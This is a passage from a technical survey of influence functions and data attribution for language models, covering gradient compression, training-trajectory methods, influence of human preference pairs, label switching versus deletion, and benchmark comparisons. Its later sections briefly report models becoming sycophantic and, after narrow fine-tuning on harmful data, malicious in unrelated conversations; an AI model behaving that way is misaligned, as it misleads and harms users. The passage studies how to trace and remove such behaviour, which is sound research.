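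Other methods compress the gradients so that they can be stored and reused for later queries. TRAK replaces each gradient with a much shorter list of random weighted sums of its entries, which roughly preserves dot products. LoGra and TrackStar reduce both the rows and columns of each layer's gradient table. For example, shrinking a table from 4,096 by 4,096 to 64 by 64 leaves 4,096 numbers instead of 16.8 million. TrackStar then applies a curvature correction calculated from the compressed gradients. LESS uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices called adapters. It computes gradients only for those adapters. All four methods lose detail, so two examples that differ mainly in ways the compression discards will get similar scores.

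Heo and colleagues' September 2026 method, eigenbasis-corrected one-bit gradient projection (EOGP), takes compression furthest. It first uses EK-FAC to select a limited set of directions and rescales the gradients so that an ordinary dot product gives the influence score. Within that set, it then finds the directions that capture most of the variation among the training gradients. Finally, for each training gradient, it stores only the sign of each coordinate and the coordinates' average magnitude for each layer matrix. For example, the coordinates 0.9, −0.4, 0.2 and −0.5 become plus, minus, plus, minus and the number 0.5. The query's gradient keeps its full precision.

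Heo and colleagues justified the second step mathematically. Future queries are unknown when the gradients are stored, so they asked which directions, for a fixed number of them, would minimise the worst error over all queries of a given size, averaged over the training examples. They proved that the best directions are those in which the gradients vary most after being rescaled by the curvature. EOGP can only approximate this in a large model. Averaging over the whole training set may be a weakness for tracing and correcting behaviour, because a habit learned from only a few dozen examples could lie mostly outside the directions that are kept.

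On GPT-2, a small and old language model, EOGP predicted the results of retraining better than the other compression methods that Heo and colleagues tested, while using a sixteenth of the storage. On fine-tuned OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, it needed less than 16 kilobytes per example and remained competitive with methods that used over 100 times as much. At that size, 25,000 examples fit into 400 megabytes. The OLMo 2 tests compared EOGP only with uncompressed influence scores, so they show that compression loses little, but not that the uncompressed scores were accurate.

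Another shortcut is to train a small model to imitate the scores. Kachler, Sileo and Denis (2026), in *Influcoder*, computed gradient similarities for a sample of examples and trained a text encoder with 68 million parameters to reproduce the rankings. Scoring a new example then requires one pass through the encoder and no gradients. When the model under study was Qwen3-4B, this was 35 times faster than LoGra. In a test of finding 66 toxic examples among 10,000, scoring took about two minutes, plus four minutes of preparation, compared with 80 minutes for LESS. The encoder's average precision was 0.646, against 0.659 for LESS.

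The encoder has the same faults as the method it imitates, including the lack of curvature correction. Kachler and colleagues also report that its performance drops significantly on kinds of data it wasn't trained on. A developer with a new complaint about a model would probably have to prepare a new encoder, or at least check that the old one still works.

A fourth approach follows the training run itself. Suppose the model saw example $z$ at step $k$ of $T$, with learning rate $\eta_k$ (the size of the step). The score is then:

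$$-\,\eta_k\,\nabla f(\theta_T)^{\top}\Big[\prod_{t=k+1}^{T-1}(I - \eta_t H_t)\Big]\nabla\mathcal{L}(z;\theta_k)$$

The example shifts the parameters at step $k$, and the product in the middle describes how each later step slightly changes that shift. With a single parameter, a curvature of 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, each later step removes a tenth of the remaining shift, so 12 percent is left after 20 steps. If the model saw the same example at every step of a long run, the remaining shifts would add up to 0.1 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 1. This is the inverse of the curvature, so in this simple case the ordinary influence function equals the sum over a whole training run.

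Methods that follow the training run require neither a true minimum nor a single training loss, so they suit chat models trained in stages. They can also distinguish between identical examples seen at the start and end of training, which an ordinary influence function scores the same. However, they need the training log and parameters saved during the run. SOURCE reduces the computation by dividing the run into a few segments and using average curvatures and gradients for each. MAGIC replays the run to compute the derivative exactly. Sindlinger and colleagues left both out of their comparison because neither scales well to many queries.

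Methods that follow the training run also need to model the optimizer correctly. Most assume plain gradient descent, but developers nearly always train language models with AdamW, which carries momentum from step to step and adjusts the step size for each parameter. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) derives a version for AdamW and compares both versions' predictions with the measured effect of leaving an example out of one training step. For a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, the correction raised the rank correlation between predicted and measured effects from 0.33 to 0.67 at the lowest learning rate tested. At a learning rate twelve times higher, the correlation rose from 0.16 to only 0.28, because larger steps make the straight-line approximation worse and the errors accumulate over the run.

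Bayesian influence functions avoid inverting a matrix at all. They use many nearby parameter settings that fit the training data about as well as the finished model, which a program collects by adding random noise to further training steps. For each setting, it records the loss on the training example and the log-probability of the query's response. If settings with a lower loss on the example tend to make the response more likely, the example gets a positive score:

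$$-\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(\mathcal{L}(z;\theta),\, f(\theta)\big)$$

Near a true minimum, these scores agree with the classical formula up to a constant, because the sampled settings spread out most in the directions where the loss curves least. But the scores contain sampling noise and depend on how far from the finished model the program searches.

LANCET has its own approximation, LinFAC, a variant of K-FAC that treats a group of layers as one unit.

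### Choosing which examples to score

Even with an efficient approximation of the curvature, influence scores require a gradient for every training example that might matter. For a whole pretraining dataset, computing these gradients would take about as much computation as the pretraining itself. Grosse and colleagues tried two ways to address this.

One way to reduce the computation is to filter the training data by word overlap first. They used TF-IDF, a standard search technique that scores a document by the words it shares with the query and gives rare words more weight. They kept the 10,000 best matches for each query and computed influence scores only for those. LANCET also filters its training data this way.

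An example the filter drops can never be found, however much it influenced the model. Suppose the query is a warm recommendation of *Gone with the Wind* that leaves out race. The filter will keep texts that mention Scarlett O'Hara or Atlanta, but it may well drop a glowing review of another old film that also leaves out race, even if the model learned the omission from a thousand such reviews. Grosse and colleagues warn that filtering biases the results significantly and hides cases where a model generalises between texts with few words in common. Tracing would add most to an ordinary text search in these cases.

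Their other solution is to score unfiltered data but compute each training example's gradient only once for many queries, since it doesn't depend on the query. Memory limits how many queries can be handled together, so they compress the query gradients after the curvature correction, and find that this barely changes the scores. Hundreds of compressed query gradients fit in memory at once, and each training gradient can be used with all of them and then discarded.

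Grosse and colleagues still scored only a fraction of the data. Based on the distribution of scores in a first scan, they estimated that for most queries about 5 million random sequences would contain as many highly influential ones as the filter had found, and they scanned at least 10 million. Ten million sequences of 512 tokens contain about 5 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of the 5.5 trillion used to pretrain the larger Olmo 3. The top-ranked passage in such a study is therefore only the highest-scoring one in a small sample, and they say they probably missed more influential sequences.

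### The cost for a fine-tuning dataset

Fine-tuning datasets are small enough to score in full. Rosser and Lee report in an Alignment Forum post that running EK-FAC on 25,000 supervised fine-tuning documents for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 took about two hours on eight Nvidia H200 processors. Most of that time went on fitting EK-FAC to the training data, which doesn't depend on the behaviour being traced, so tracing a second behaviour takes much less time.

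In this reduced setup, Rosser and Lee had fine-tuned the model with LoRA, left out documents longer than 8,192 tokens, and used a 1 percent sample of the data. If computing time grew in proportion to the number of documents, the full dataset would take about 1,600 processor-hours. The later training stages of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 took nine days on 1,024 processors, or roughly 220,000 processor-hours. The comparison is rough because Olmo 3 is a larger model and was trained on different chips, but tracing would clearly be a small part of the total computing time.

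Rosser and Lee tested whether the ranking was useful by removing the highest-scoring documents for each behaviour and retraining the model. This retraining took up most of their time and computing resources.

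## How is influence measured when the training data are human preferences?

The influence function has the same form for preference pairs as for SFT documents, but the loss changes because the model learns from the difference between two texts instead of imitating one. The new loss affects what the scores measure and what a developer can do with a pair after finding it.

### The influence of one comparison

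Suppose a reward model scores both responses in a pair. The margin $m$ is the preferred response's score minus the rejected one's, $r(x, y^{+}) - r(x, y^{-})$. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of the recorded judgement is $\sigma(m) = 1/(1+e^{-m})$, and the loss on the pair $d$ is the logarithm of that probability with the sign reversed:

$$\mathcal{L}(d;\theta) = -\log \sigma(m)$$

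The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.13 at a margin of 2 and 0.018 at a margin of 4. Its gradient is:

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}(d;\theta) = -\,\sigma(-m)\,g, \qquad g = \nabla r(x, y^{+}) - \nabla r(x, y^{-})$$

Here $g$ is the direction in which the margin grows fastest. Its weight, $\sigma(-m)$, is the probability that the reward model gives to the opposite judgement. The weight is 0.50 at a margin of zero, 0.12 at 2 and 0.018 at 4, so a pair that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin has almost no gradient. Putting this gradient into the influence formula gives:

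$$\mathcal{I}_f(d) = \sigma(-m)\;\nabla f(\theta^*)^{\top} H^{-1} g$$

$H$ is now the Hessian of the average preference loss. The query is usually a validation set of other comparisons, and $f$ is the log-probability that the reward model gives to the judgements in that set. A positive score means more weight on the training pair brings the reward model closer to those judgements.

Because $g$ is a difference, anything that affects both responses equally cancels out. If two recommendations of *Gone with the Wind* share a plot summary and only one mentions race, most of what remains in $g$ concerns the mention of race. In real pairs, the two responses usually differ in length, tone and accuracy as well, and the label doesn't record which difference mattered to the judge.

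### Deleting a judgement or switching it

If people have reversed a judgement, a developer can delete the preference pair that recorded it or switch the pair's label so that the rejected response becomes the preferred one. Deletion is an extreme case of reweighting, which changes how much an example counts but not its content. Switching the label is a form of rewriting, because it changes which response the model is trained to prefer.

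To compare the two, hold the parameters and the curvature fixed and ask how much each action changes the total gradient. Deleting the pair removes a gradient of weight $\sigma(-m)$. Switching it removes the same gradient and adds one for the opposite judgement, whose weight is $\sigma(m)$. Both changes point in the same direction, and their weights always add up to 1:

$$\underbrace{\sigma(-m)\,g}_{\text{old judgement removed}} + \underbrace{\sigma(m)\,g}_{\text{new judgement added}} = g$$

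| Margin before the change | Weight of the change from deleting | Weight of the change from switching | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.881 | 1 | 1.1 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.119 | 1 | 8.4 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 1 | 56 |

At a margin of 4, switching a label therefore changes the gradient about 56 times as much as deleting the example. Holding the curvature fixed is reasonable here because the second derivative of the loss with respect to the margin, $\sigma(m)\,\sigma(-m)$, is the same for either label, so switching leaves the Gauss–Newton matrix unchanged.

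This suggests that deletion is a weak remedy for reversed preferences. Once a model has learned an old judgement thoroughly, it ranks the pair by a wide margin $m$, and the pair contributes almost nothing that deletion could remove. How a developer should rank pairs by influence also depends on whether the plan is to delete them or switch them. Dividing the ordinary influence score by $\sigma(-m)$ gives the predicted effect of switching. Suppose one pair has a margin of 4, a second has a margin of zero, and the first pair's direction matters ten times as much to the query. Their ordinary scores are in the ratio 0.18 to 0.50, so the second pair looks more important, but switching the first would have ten times the effect.

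These results are first-order, so they describe small changes. If 982 of 1,000 judges chose response A over response B, the margin is 4. Deleting one of the 982 judgements lowers the fitted probability of A by 0.000018, and switching it lowers the probability by 0.001, again about 56 times as much. But lowering the probability to one half would take 482 switches or 964 deletions, only twice as many, because each deletion lowers the probability by more as the margin shrinks. If all 1,000 judges had chosen A, however, deleting judgements could never make the remaining data favour B.

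Wrongly switching a pair also does more damage than wrongly deleting it. Switching assumes that people now hold the opposite view, but people who drop a standard don't always adopt its opposite. The advantage of switching may not appear in practice either. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) found that switching small numbers of traced pairs reduced the unwanted behaviour less than deleting them did.

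### From the judgement to the language model

So far the scores describe a reward model, but users talk to a language model. With DPO the step from one to the other is short, because the language model supplies the score itself:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

$\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability the model assigns to the response, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability under the starting model, and $\beta$ is a constant that controls how far training moves the model from its start. The starting model is frozen, so its terms have zero gradient, and $g$ becomes $\beta\,[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y^{+} \mid x) - \nabla\log\pi_\theta(y^{-} \mid x)]$. Everything above about deletion and switching still applies.

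The DPO margin starts at zero for every pair and measures how far the gap between the two log-probabilities has moved since, multiplied by $\beta$. If $\beta$ is 0.1, a margin of 4 means that the gap has moved by 40 in favour of the preferred response. If the rejected response's log-probability started out 60 higher, it is still 20 higher, and the model is still more likely to write that response. A developer therefore can't conclude from a wide DPO margin that the model's answers follow the judgement.

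In reinforcement learning, the human preference pairs affect the language model only through the reward model. By the chain rule, a pair's influence on the language model is the product of the pair's effect on the reward model and the reward model's effect on the outcome of reinforcement learning. The influence formula gives the first effect, but computing the second would require differentiating through the whole run, including the random sampling of responses.

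If reinforcement learning reached its theoretical optimum, a change in the reward margin between two responses would change their log-odds by that amount divided by $\beta$, the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Real runs stop before the optimum and cover only the responses that the model generates. An outdated judgement about a kind of answer the language model never generates may therefore have no effect on that model, however much it shifts the reward model.

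Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, avoided the problem by scoring pairs against the reward model only. Their work is now mainly of historical interest, as an early adaptation of influence functions to the SFT, reward modelling and DPO losses. They trained four models with up to 7 billion parameters on general preference data from the AI company Anthropic, and found that the models agreed with stereotypes far more often afterwards. They looked for the cause by using the models' own answers from before and after each training stage as the two halves of a validation pair. The resulting scores mostly matched their intuitions about which examples were harmful. They suggested removing such examples but didn't test this. They also justified their approximation on the grounds that the losses are convex, but the losses are convex in the margin, not in a neural network's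 parameters.

### Finding biased judgements with a small validation set

Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, tested whether influence scores can find bad judgements in a set of preference pairs. They made two biased versions of 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data by switching labels. In one version, they switched 6.56 percent of the labels to wrongly favour the longer response. In the other, they switched 4.17 percent to favour the response that two language models rated as more sycophantic. They then trained a reward model based on Llama 3 8B on each version.

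The validation sets were made of separate pairs from the same collection. The length set had 2,629 pairs in which the judge had preferred the shorter response, and the sycophancy set had 171 in which the judge had preferred the less sycophantic one. The influence scores track the validation loss, so their sign is the reverse of the one used here, and a high score marks a pair that works against the validation judgements.

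To keep the computation manageable, the researchers trained only LoRA adapters, approximated the inverse Hessian with DataInf, and compressed each gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. Compressing the gradients for 100,000 pairs took 11.1 hours. Scoring those pairs against a validation set of 1,000 pairs then took 92 seconds, so trying a new validation set takes little time.

Accuracy here is the chance that a planted label scores higher than an untouched one, where 0.5 is guessing. Influence scores reached 0.80 for length and 0.71 for sycophancy. Four simpler methods, which used either distances between the model's internal activations or the reward model's uncertainty, scored between 0.53 and 0.62. Influence scores also caught more planted labels than GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro did at the same rate of false alarms. Both models date from 2024, so the comparison is weak evidence of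 how a current model would do.

Even with an accuracy of 0.80, a developer would have to flag about a third of the untouched labels to catch 80 percent of the planted length labels. In this experiment, about one in seven flagged pairs would then have a planted label, compared with about one in sixteen for sycophancy.

Some of the false alarms may have been real faults in the original data. To check, the researchers trained on the original labels and took the 100 pairs that scored worst on the length test. Four people, two of them authors, judged these pairs without seeing the labels. They disagreed with 47 of the labels, compared with 13 in a random sample of 100. On the sycophancy test, they disagreed with 55, compared with 33 in the random sample.

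Min and colleagues then switched the labels of the highest-scoring pairs and retrained the reward model. Switching 9.84 percent of the length data raised accuracy on the concise validation pairs from 50 to 64 percent, compared with 59 percent for a model trained on the data without planted labels. But they had used the same validation pairs to choose which labels to switch, and they did not compare the result with switching random labels. Accuracy on the opposite set, where judges had preferred the longer response, fell from 45 to 38 percent. Weighted by the size of the two sets, overall accuracy rose from 47 to 49 percent, which is no better than chance. The switching seems to have changed the model's preference for length much more than its ability to recognise a good answer. Overall accuracy rose more in the sycophancy experiment, from 64 to 70 percent on 321 pairs.

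Planted labels are also an easier target than a bias that developed naturally. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes an attempt to remove sycophancy from a DPO-trained model by deleting 60,000 pairs. These had been traced by comparing internal activations, not with influence functions. Sycophancy did not go down, which suggests that its source was spread thinly across the data.

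The composition of the validation set mattered greatly. When Min and colleagues replaced the concise pairs with pairs in which judges had preferred the longer response, accuracy at finding the planted length labels dropped from 0.80 to 0.20, almost completely reversing the scores. Accuracy also fell, to 0.62, when the validation pairs came from HelpSteer2, a collection with different kinds of prompts and with responses from a newer model. The size of the set mattered less, since about 50 pairs were enough for length and 100 for sycophancy.

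A second experiment used influence scores to correct the judges' standards instead of individual labels. Each response in HelpSteer2 has human ratings for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Min and colleagues simulated an expert and a non-expert who judge responses by a weighted sum of these ratings, but with different weights. The expert's weight on verbosity, for example, is negative, while the non-expert's is positive. The non-expert labelled 8,218 training pairs, and the expert labelled only 432 validation pairs.

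The researchers trained a reward model on the non-expert's labels and scored each pair against the expert's. They split the training pairs at the median score and fitted a linear classifier that used the ratings to distinguish the two halves. The classifier's weights became the non-expert's new standard. Across five non-experts, average agreement with the expert's labels started at about 73 percent and rose by 15.8 percent, while two distance-based methods lowered it. All the experts and non-experts were simulated, and they agreed on every rating and differed only in how they weighted the ratings. The experiment still resembles preference drift quite closely, because a large set of labels follows one standard and a small set follows another.

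### Pruning preference data

In *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025) tested whether removing the worst-scoring pairs improves a reward model, using a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and about 8,500 pairs of short summaries. They scored each training pair against 100 randomly chosen validation pairs, removed the worst, and retrained from the original checkpoint. They computed the inverse-curvature product with conjugate gradients, an iterative method for solving large systems of equations.

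Removing 10 percent of the pairs gave the best result, raising accuracy by 1.5 percent, but the gain was not statistically significant. On a test set of 1,000 pairs, a single accuracy figure has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. The texts being summarised were also left out to save computation, so the reward model had to judge summaries without them.

Their comparison with plain gradient similarity, which leaves out the curvature, is more informative. Gradient similarity was about as good as random choice at finding harmful pairs, but better than influence functions at finding helpful ones. Removing the 30 percent of pairs that gradient similarity ranked as most helpful reduced the reward model's accuracy to chance, whereas removing the top 30 percent by influence score left it at about 56 percent. Finding outdated pairs is more like finding harmful pairs than helpful ones,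 so the comparison is weak evidence for including the curvature.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, found that training on pairs that looked moderately helpful worked better than training on those that looked most helpful. They ran DPO on two small models with 5,000 pairs and scored each pair by gradient similarity with 3,000 validation pairs. They then continued training separately on the lowest, middle and highest thirds by score. The lowest third made the models worse on 300 test pairs, as expected. The highest third helped at first, but the test loss later rose as the models widened the margin between preferred and rejected responses for a few pairs at the expense of many others. Only the middle third gave steady improvement. The researchers attributed these results to the validation set being an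 imperfect guide to what people prefer.

Their results also show that pairs with wider margins tended to score higher in these models, even though the formula shrinks a pair's score as its margin widens. The correlation was 0.67 on the 1-billion-parameter Llama model. A pair whose direction agrees with most of the other data gets both a wide margin and a high score, and the effect of that agreement can outweigh the shrinking factor when margins are moderate.

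Computing the influence scores for the Llama model took about ten hours on one H100 processor. Zhang, Wang and colleagues therefore built a substitute that needs no gradients and took five minutes. Their main result, an average win-rate improvement of 13.58 percent with 50 to 64 percent of the data, comes from this substitute, so it isn't evidence about influence scores.

### Scoring the model's own responses

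In reinforcement learning, one can also score the responses that the model writes during training, called rollouts. Shu, Zhang and Hullman (2026), in *Learning from the Right Rollouts*, did this for proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. PPO makes a response more likely if its reward was higher than expected and less likely if it was lower. Their method, I-PPO, scores each rollout $z$ before the update:

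$$\text{score}(z) = \nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}}(z;\theta)\cdot\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\text{validation set};\theta)$$

The validation set contains worked solutions of the kind people want. A rollout has a positive score if learning from it also makes those solutions more likely. I-PPO discards rollouts with negative scores and weights the rest in proportion to their scores. It uses no Hessian, so it belongs with TracIn rather than influence functions proper.

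Shu and colleagues tested five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics, physics and everyday reasoning, and compared I-PPO with ordinary PPO, SFT and another reinforcement learning algorithm. They report a statistically significant improvement in 36 of 45 settings. On a set of school mathematics problems, the smallest model, Rho-1B, answered 46 percent correctly with I-PPO and 40 percent with PPO. Discarding half the rollouts at random gave worse results than I-PPO, so the scores account for at least part of the gain. Part may still come from the worked solutions, which ordinary PPO doesn't use in its updates.

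Among rollouts with correct answers, those with negative scores more often contained faulty reasoning. GPT-4o labelled the reasoning, and its labels matched human judgement in 93 of 100 checked cases. A response can also earn a high reward for the wrong reasons when the rewards reflect human preferences. If a reward model still favoured an outdated kind of answer, using a validation set of currently acceptable answers might filter out the rollouts that the model rewards by mistake. Shu and colleagues did not test this, and their rewards were based on correct answers, not human preferences.

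I-PPO also can't trace a finished model's behaviour back to its source. Each score covers a single round of updates, but a rollout affects later rounds too, by changing the model that generates their rollouts. Removing a rollout would therefore change the later training data, which the classical formula treats as fixed. *A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) likewise measures influence one round at a time in an experiment on making a model less toxic, while *RL-IF* (2026) aims to track influence beyond a single round. *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance* (2025) scores the training prompts instead of the responses. None of these scores can be traced to a particular human judgement, because those judgements affect training only through the reward model.

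### Using today's judgements to find outdated pairs

Min and colleagues' procedure suggests a way to find outdated pairs in the training data for reward models and DPO. A developer would draw perhaps 100 pairs at random from the old collection, hold them out of training, and ask people today which response they prefer. Using the same collection avoids the loss of accuracy that came with HelpSteer2. The developer would then score every training pair against the new judgements. Pairs with strongly negative scores push the model away from what people now prefer, and a person could check those pairs before switching their labels or deleting them.

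Unlike Son and colleagues' method, which gives older pairs less weight, this one needs no record of when each judgement was made, and it could in principle leave alone an old judgement that people still hold.

The new judgements would reflect noise as well as changed preferences. At the rate of reversal in Keswani and colleagues' kidney experiments, 6 to 20 of the 100 new judgements might differ from the old ones even if nobody's considered view had changed, so it would help to ask several people, more than once. Other preferences are also likely to confound the search. If today's judges prefer shorter answers, for example, it will turn up long-winded pairs along with outdated ones. One remedy is to score the training pairs against both the old and the new judgements on the same 100 pairs and subtract one score from the other, so that only the reversed judgements affect the ranking.

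No published study appears to have run this search on preferences that changed over time. Min and colleagues' survey comes closest, perhaps by accident. Their annotators judged pairs that other people had labelled several years earlier, and the researchers counted every disagreement as a labelling error. Some of those 47 labels may have been correct when they were made. A proper test would need pairs that the same kind of people had judged at both dates, and it would have to compare influence scores with the cheaper option of asking a current language model to relabel the old pairs.

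## Do the highest-scoring examples account for the behaviour?

Min and colleagues could check their rankings because they had planted the faulty labels themselves. When a behaviour develops naturally, nobody has a list of the examples that caused it. Researchers can then check whether the top-ranked examples have the relevant property, such as stating the fact that the model repeated. Alternatively, they can retrain the model without certain examples and see whether its behaviour changes as predicted from the influence scores.

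These checks can give opposite results. The hundred top-ranked examples could all have the property, but deleting them would change nothing if enough similar ones remained. Or the model might have learned to leave race out of its recommendation of *Gone with the Wind* from reviews of other old films, and someone looking for the title would count those reviews as mistakes.

### Reading the top-ranked passages

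Grosse and colleagues relied mainly on reading the top-ranked passages, which they compared across models with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. As with the shutdown query, the passages for larger models were more often related to the query in theme. But influence fell to almost zero when a passage's key phrases came in the opposite order from the query. For example, if the query completes "The first president of the United States was" with "George Washington", a passage that names Washington before the office has almost no influence.

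A low score for the reversed passage may be accurate if the model itself learns a fact in only one direction. Reading the passages can't show whether the score is accurate, and readers can find a connection between many pairs of texts once they know that one ranks highly for the other. Comparing the scores with the PBRF can't show this either, since it checks the calculation and not whether the passages mattered in training.

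### Removing a grammatical rule from the training data

Sindlinger and colleagues set up a test in which they knew roughly the right answer. They trained two models from scratch, one on a whole corpus and one on the same corpus without the sentences with a chosen property. If only the first model learned the behaviour, the removed sentences were probably responsible, and a good method should rank them near the top.

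The properties included four rules of English grammar. The models were versions of GPT-2 with 125 or 356 million parameters, trained on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens of freely licensed text. For each rule, the researchers took pairs of sentences that differ only in whether they follow it, keeping those that the full model got right and the reduced model got wrong. They ranked a sample of 5 million training sentences by the contrast described earlier, which is the score for the correct sentence minus the score for the incorrect one.

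The comparison covered plain gradient similarity, TrackStar and K-FAC, all with compressed gradients. The table gives the results for the models trained on 5.6 billion tokens. The accuracy columns show how often each model preferred the correct sentence; guessing would give 50 percent. The last three columns show the percentage of the ten top-ranked sentences that had the property.

| Rule | Accuracy, full data | Accuracy, reduced data | Gradient similarity | TrackStar | K-FAC |
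|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The boy hurt himself", not "herself" | 75 | 50 | 12 | 20 | 30 |
| "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore" | 86 | 54 | 35 | 45 | 51 |
| "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | 98 | 91 | 77 | 78 | 86 |
| "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?" | 59 | 45 | 37 | 15 | 50 |

K-FAC did best on all four rules, which supports correcting for curvature. But on the question rule, TrackStar, which uses a cruder correction, did worse than plain gradient similarity, which uses none.

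The baseline was BM25, a standard search formula that scores texts by the words they share with a query. It found "himself" sentences perfectly, matched the best influence method on questions, and did worse on the other two rules. Its perfect result isn't surprising, because the two test sentences differ only in the word "himself" or "herself", and the researchers used the same word forms to decide which training sentences counted as relevant.

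K-FAC may have found more useful sentences for that rule than the 30 percent figure suggests. Many of the top-ranked sentences that weren't exact matches contained related evidence. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" links "boy" with a masculine pronoun. The share of exact matches was higher for models trained on less text, so those trained on more text may have been drawing on more varied evidence.

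Another explanation is that the scores partly reflect resemblance to the query, regardless of what the model learned. Sindlinger and colleagues repeated the ranking for sentence pairs where the removed sentences had not determined whether the model was right. A method that detects learning should find fewer of the removed sentences for these pairs. It nearly always did, but the difference was small for the "himself" and question rules.

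The ground truth is also imperfect. In a hand check of 100 candidate sentences for the question rule, the filter found only 62 percent of the relevant sentences, and 62 percent of the sentences it selected were relevant. Each model was trained only once. Sindlinger and colleagues conclude that the top-ranked sentences are relevant on average but often lack the target property.

One result supports writing queries that pair an outdated answer with an acceptable one. For the "himself" and "anymore" rules, ranking sentences by their influence on the correct sentence alone worked much worse than ranking them by their influence on the contrast between the correct and incorrect sentences.

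### Facts and word matching

Sindlinger and colleagues ran the same kind of test on facts, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. They trained a model on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia and tested it on 3,221 facts whose two names appeared together in at least ten sentences. They counted a fact as learned if the model ranked the right answer first under three different wordings, and it had learned 659. They then removed every sentence they could identify as containing both names of a learned fact, as well as sentences containing only one of the names if that name was not too common, and trained a new model.

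The new model still got 398 of the 659 facts right. The filter may have missed some variants of the names, and a model can also guess a common answer or infer one from related facts. The new model also got 158 facts right that the original had missed. For instance, once "Warsaw" was removed from the data, it no longer competed with "Prague" as the capital of the Czech Republic. Behaviour based on an outdated preference may likewise survive the deletion of nearly every example that states the preference outright.

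That left 261 facts for which the removed sentences made the difference. At most 26 percent of the ten top-ranked sentences for these facts contained both names. (The best figure for the model trained on 5.6 billion tokens of freely licensed text was 35 percent, from only 52 facts.) With K-FAC, two-thirds of the top-ranked Wikipedia sentences contained only one of the names. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", which ranked highly because dividing each gradient by its length gives more weight to a name in a very short text.

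Earlier studies had similar trouble, according to Sindlinger and colleagues' summary. Chang and colleagues found that BM25 was better than TrackStar at retrieving texts that state a fact. Akyürek and colleagues fine-tuned a model on facts it didn't already know, and BM25 again beat both TracIn and a comparison of text embeddings. Ruis and colleagues used EK-FAC on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters and found supporting documents among the top 500 in only 30 to 55 percent of cases.

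These comparisons favour word matching partly because they count a text as correct if it states the relevant fact, and finding such texts is a search problem. But the hundredth statement of a fact may change the model very little, so a low influence score for it isn't necessarily an error.

Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) tried to remove the advantage of shared words in *DATE-LM*, a benchmark for attribution methods, by replacing names in the supporting texts with related but wrong ones, such as Google for Microsoft. On a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, BM25 then retrieved 24 percent of the supporting texts in its top 50, compared with 49 percent for EK-FAC and 58 percent for gradient similarity. These figures only partly support their conclusion that attribution consistently beats the simpler methods, because comparing the model's internal activations, which requires no gradients,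 retrieved 55 percent. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it tied with gradient similarity at about 63 percent.

### Similar examples with opposite lessons

The same benchmark produced a more worrying result for outdated preferences. Jiao and colleagues mixed fewer than 100 unsafe examples into 10,000 harmless conversations, fine-tuned models on the mixture, and ranked the training data by influence on other unsafe examples. They then repeated the test after adding similar-looking safe examples, such as polite refusals of harmful requests.

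The table shows the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 if every unsafe example ranks above every safe one. The first three rows are for the 1-billion-parameter Llama model. WildGuard is a separate language model trained to recognise unsafe text.

| Method | Ordinary harmless data | With similar-looking safe examples |
|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Gradient similarity | 0.69 | 0.51 |
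| Similarity of internal activations | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| WildGuard | 0.83 | 0.82 |

The attribution methods often flagged the refusals as unsafe. A refusal shares its topic and much of its vocabulary with a harmful answer, but it teaches the model to do the opposite. A developer who has already started updating a dataset would face the same problem. The dataset would contain both newer recommendations of *Gone with the Wind* that discuss race and older ones that don't, and tracing the outdated answer might flag the newer ones for deletion. Contrasting unsafe answers with safe ones might have helped, but the methods in this test did not do this.

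The benchmark also gives a reason to compare against random selection. When Jiao and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on data chosen by LESS, the model scored 60.0, 59.5 and 64.2 percent on three tests of knowledge, mathematics and reasoning. With randomly chosen data, the average scores were 60.2, 59.6 and 65.6 percent, using about a tenth of the computation.

### Tracing a trait instead of a text

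Another way to make scores depend less on the query's wording is *Concept Influence*, which replaces the text with a pattern inside the model. The pattern is a direction, $v$, in the activations, the long list of numbers that each layer produces as the model reads. Researchers can often find a direction for a trait by training a simple classifier to recognise the trait from the activations. The query is then the strength of the activations in that direction:

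$$f(\theta) = v^{\top} a_{\ell}(x;\theta)$$

Here $a_{\ell}(x;\theta)$ stands for the activations of layer $\ell$ on text $x$. The rest of the influence formula, including the EK-FAC curvature, stays the same.

The main tests used models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on data that were half benign and half harmful, such as bad medical advice or code with security faults. Training on such narrow data can make a model malicious in unrelated conversations. Another language model rated this malice from 0 to 100. For all four datasets, removing the examples with the highest Concept Influence scores reduced the malice rating more than removing those with the highest ordinary influence scores.

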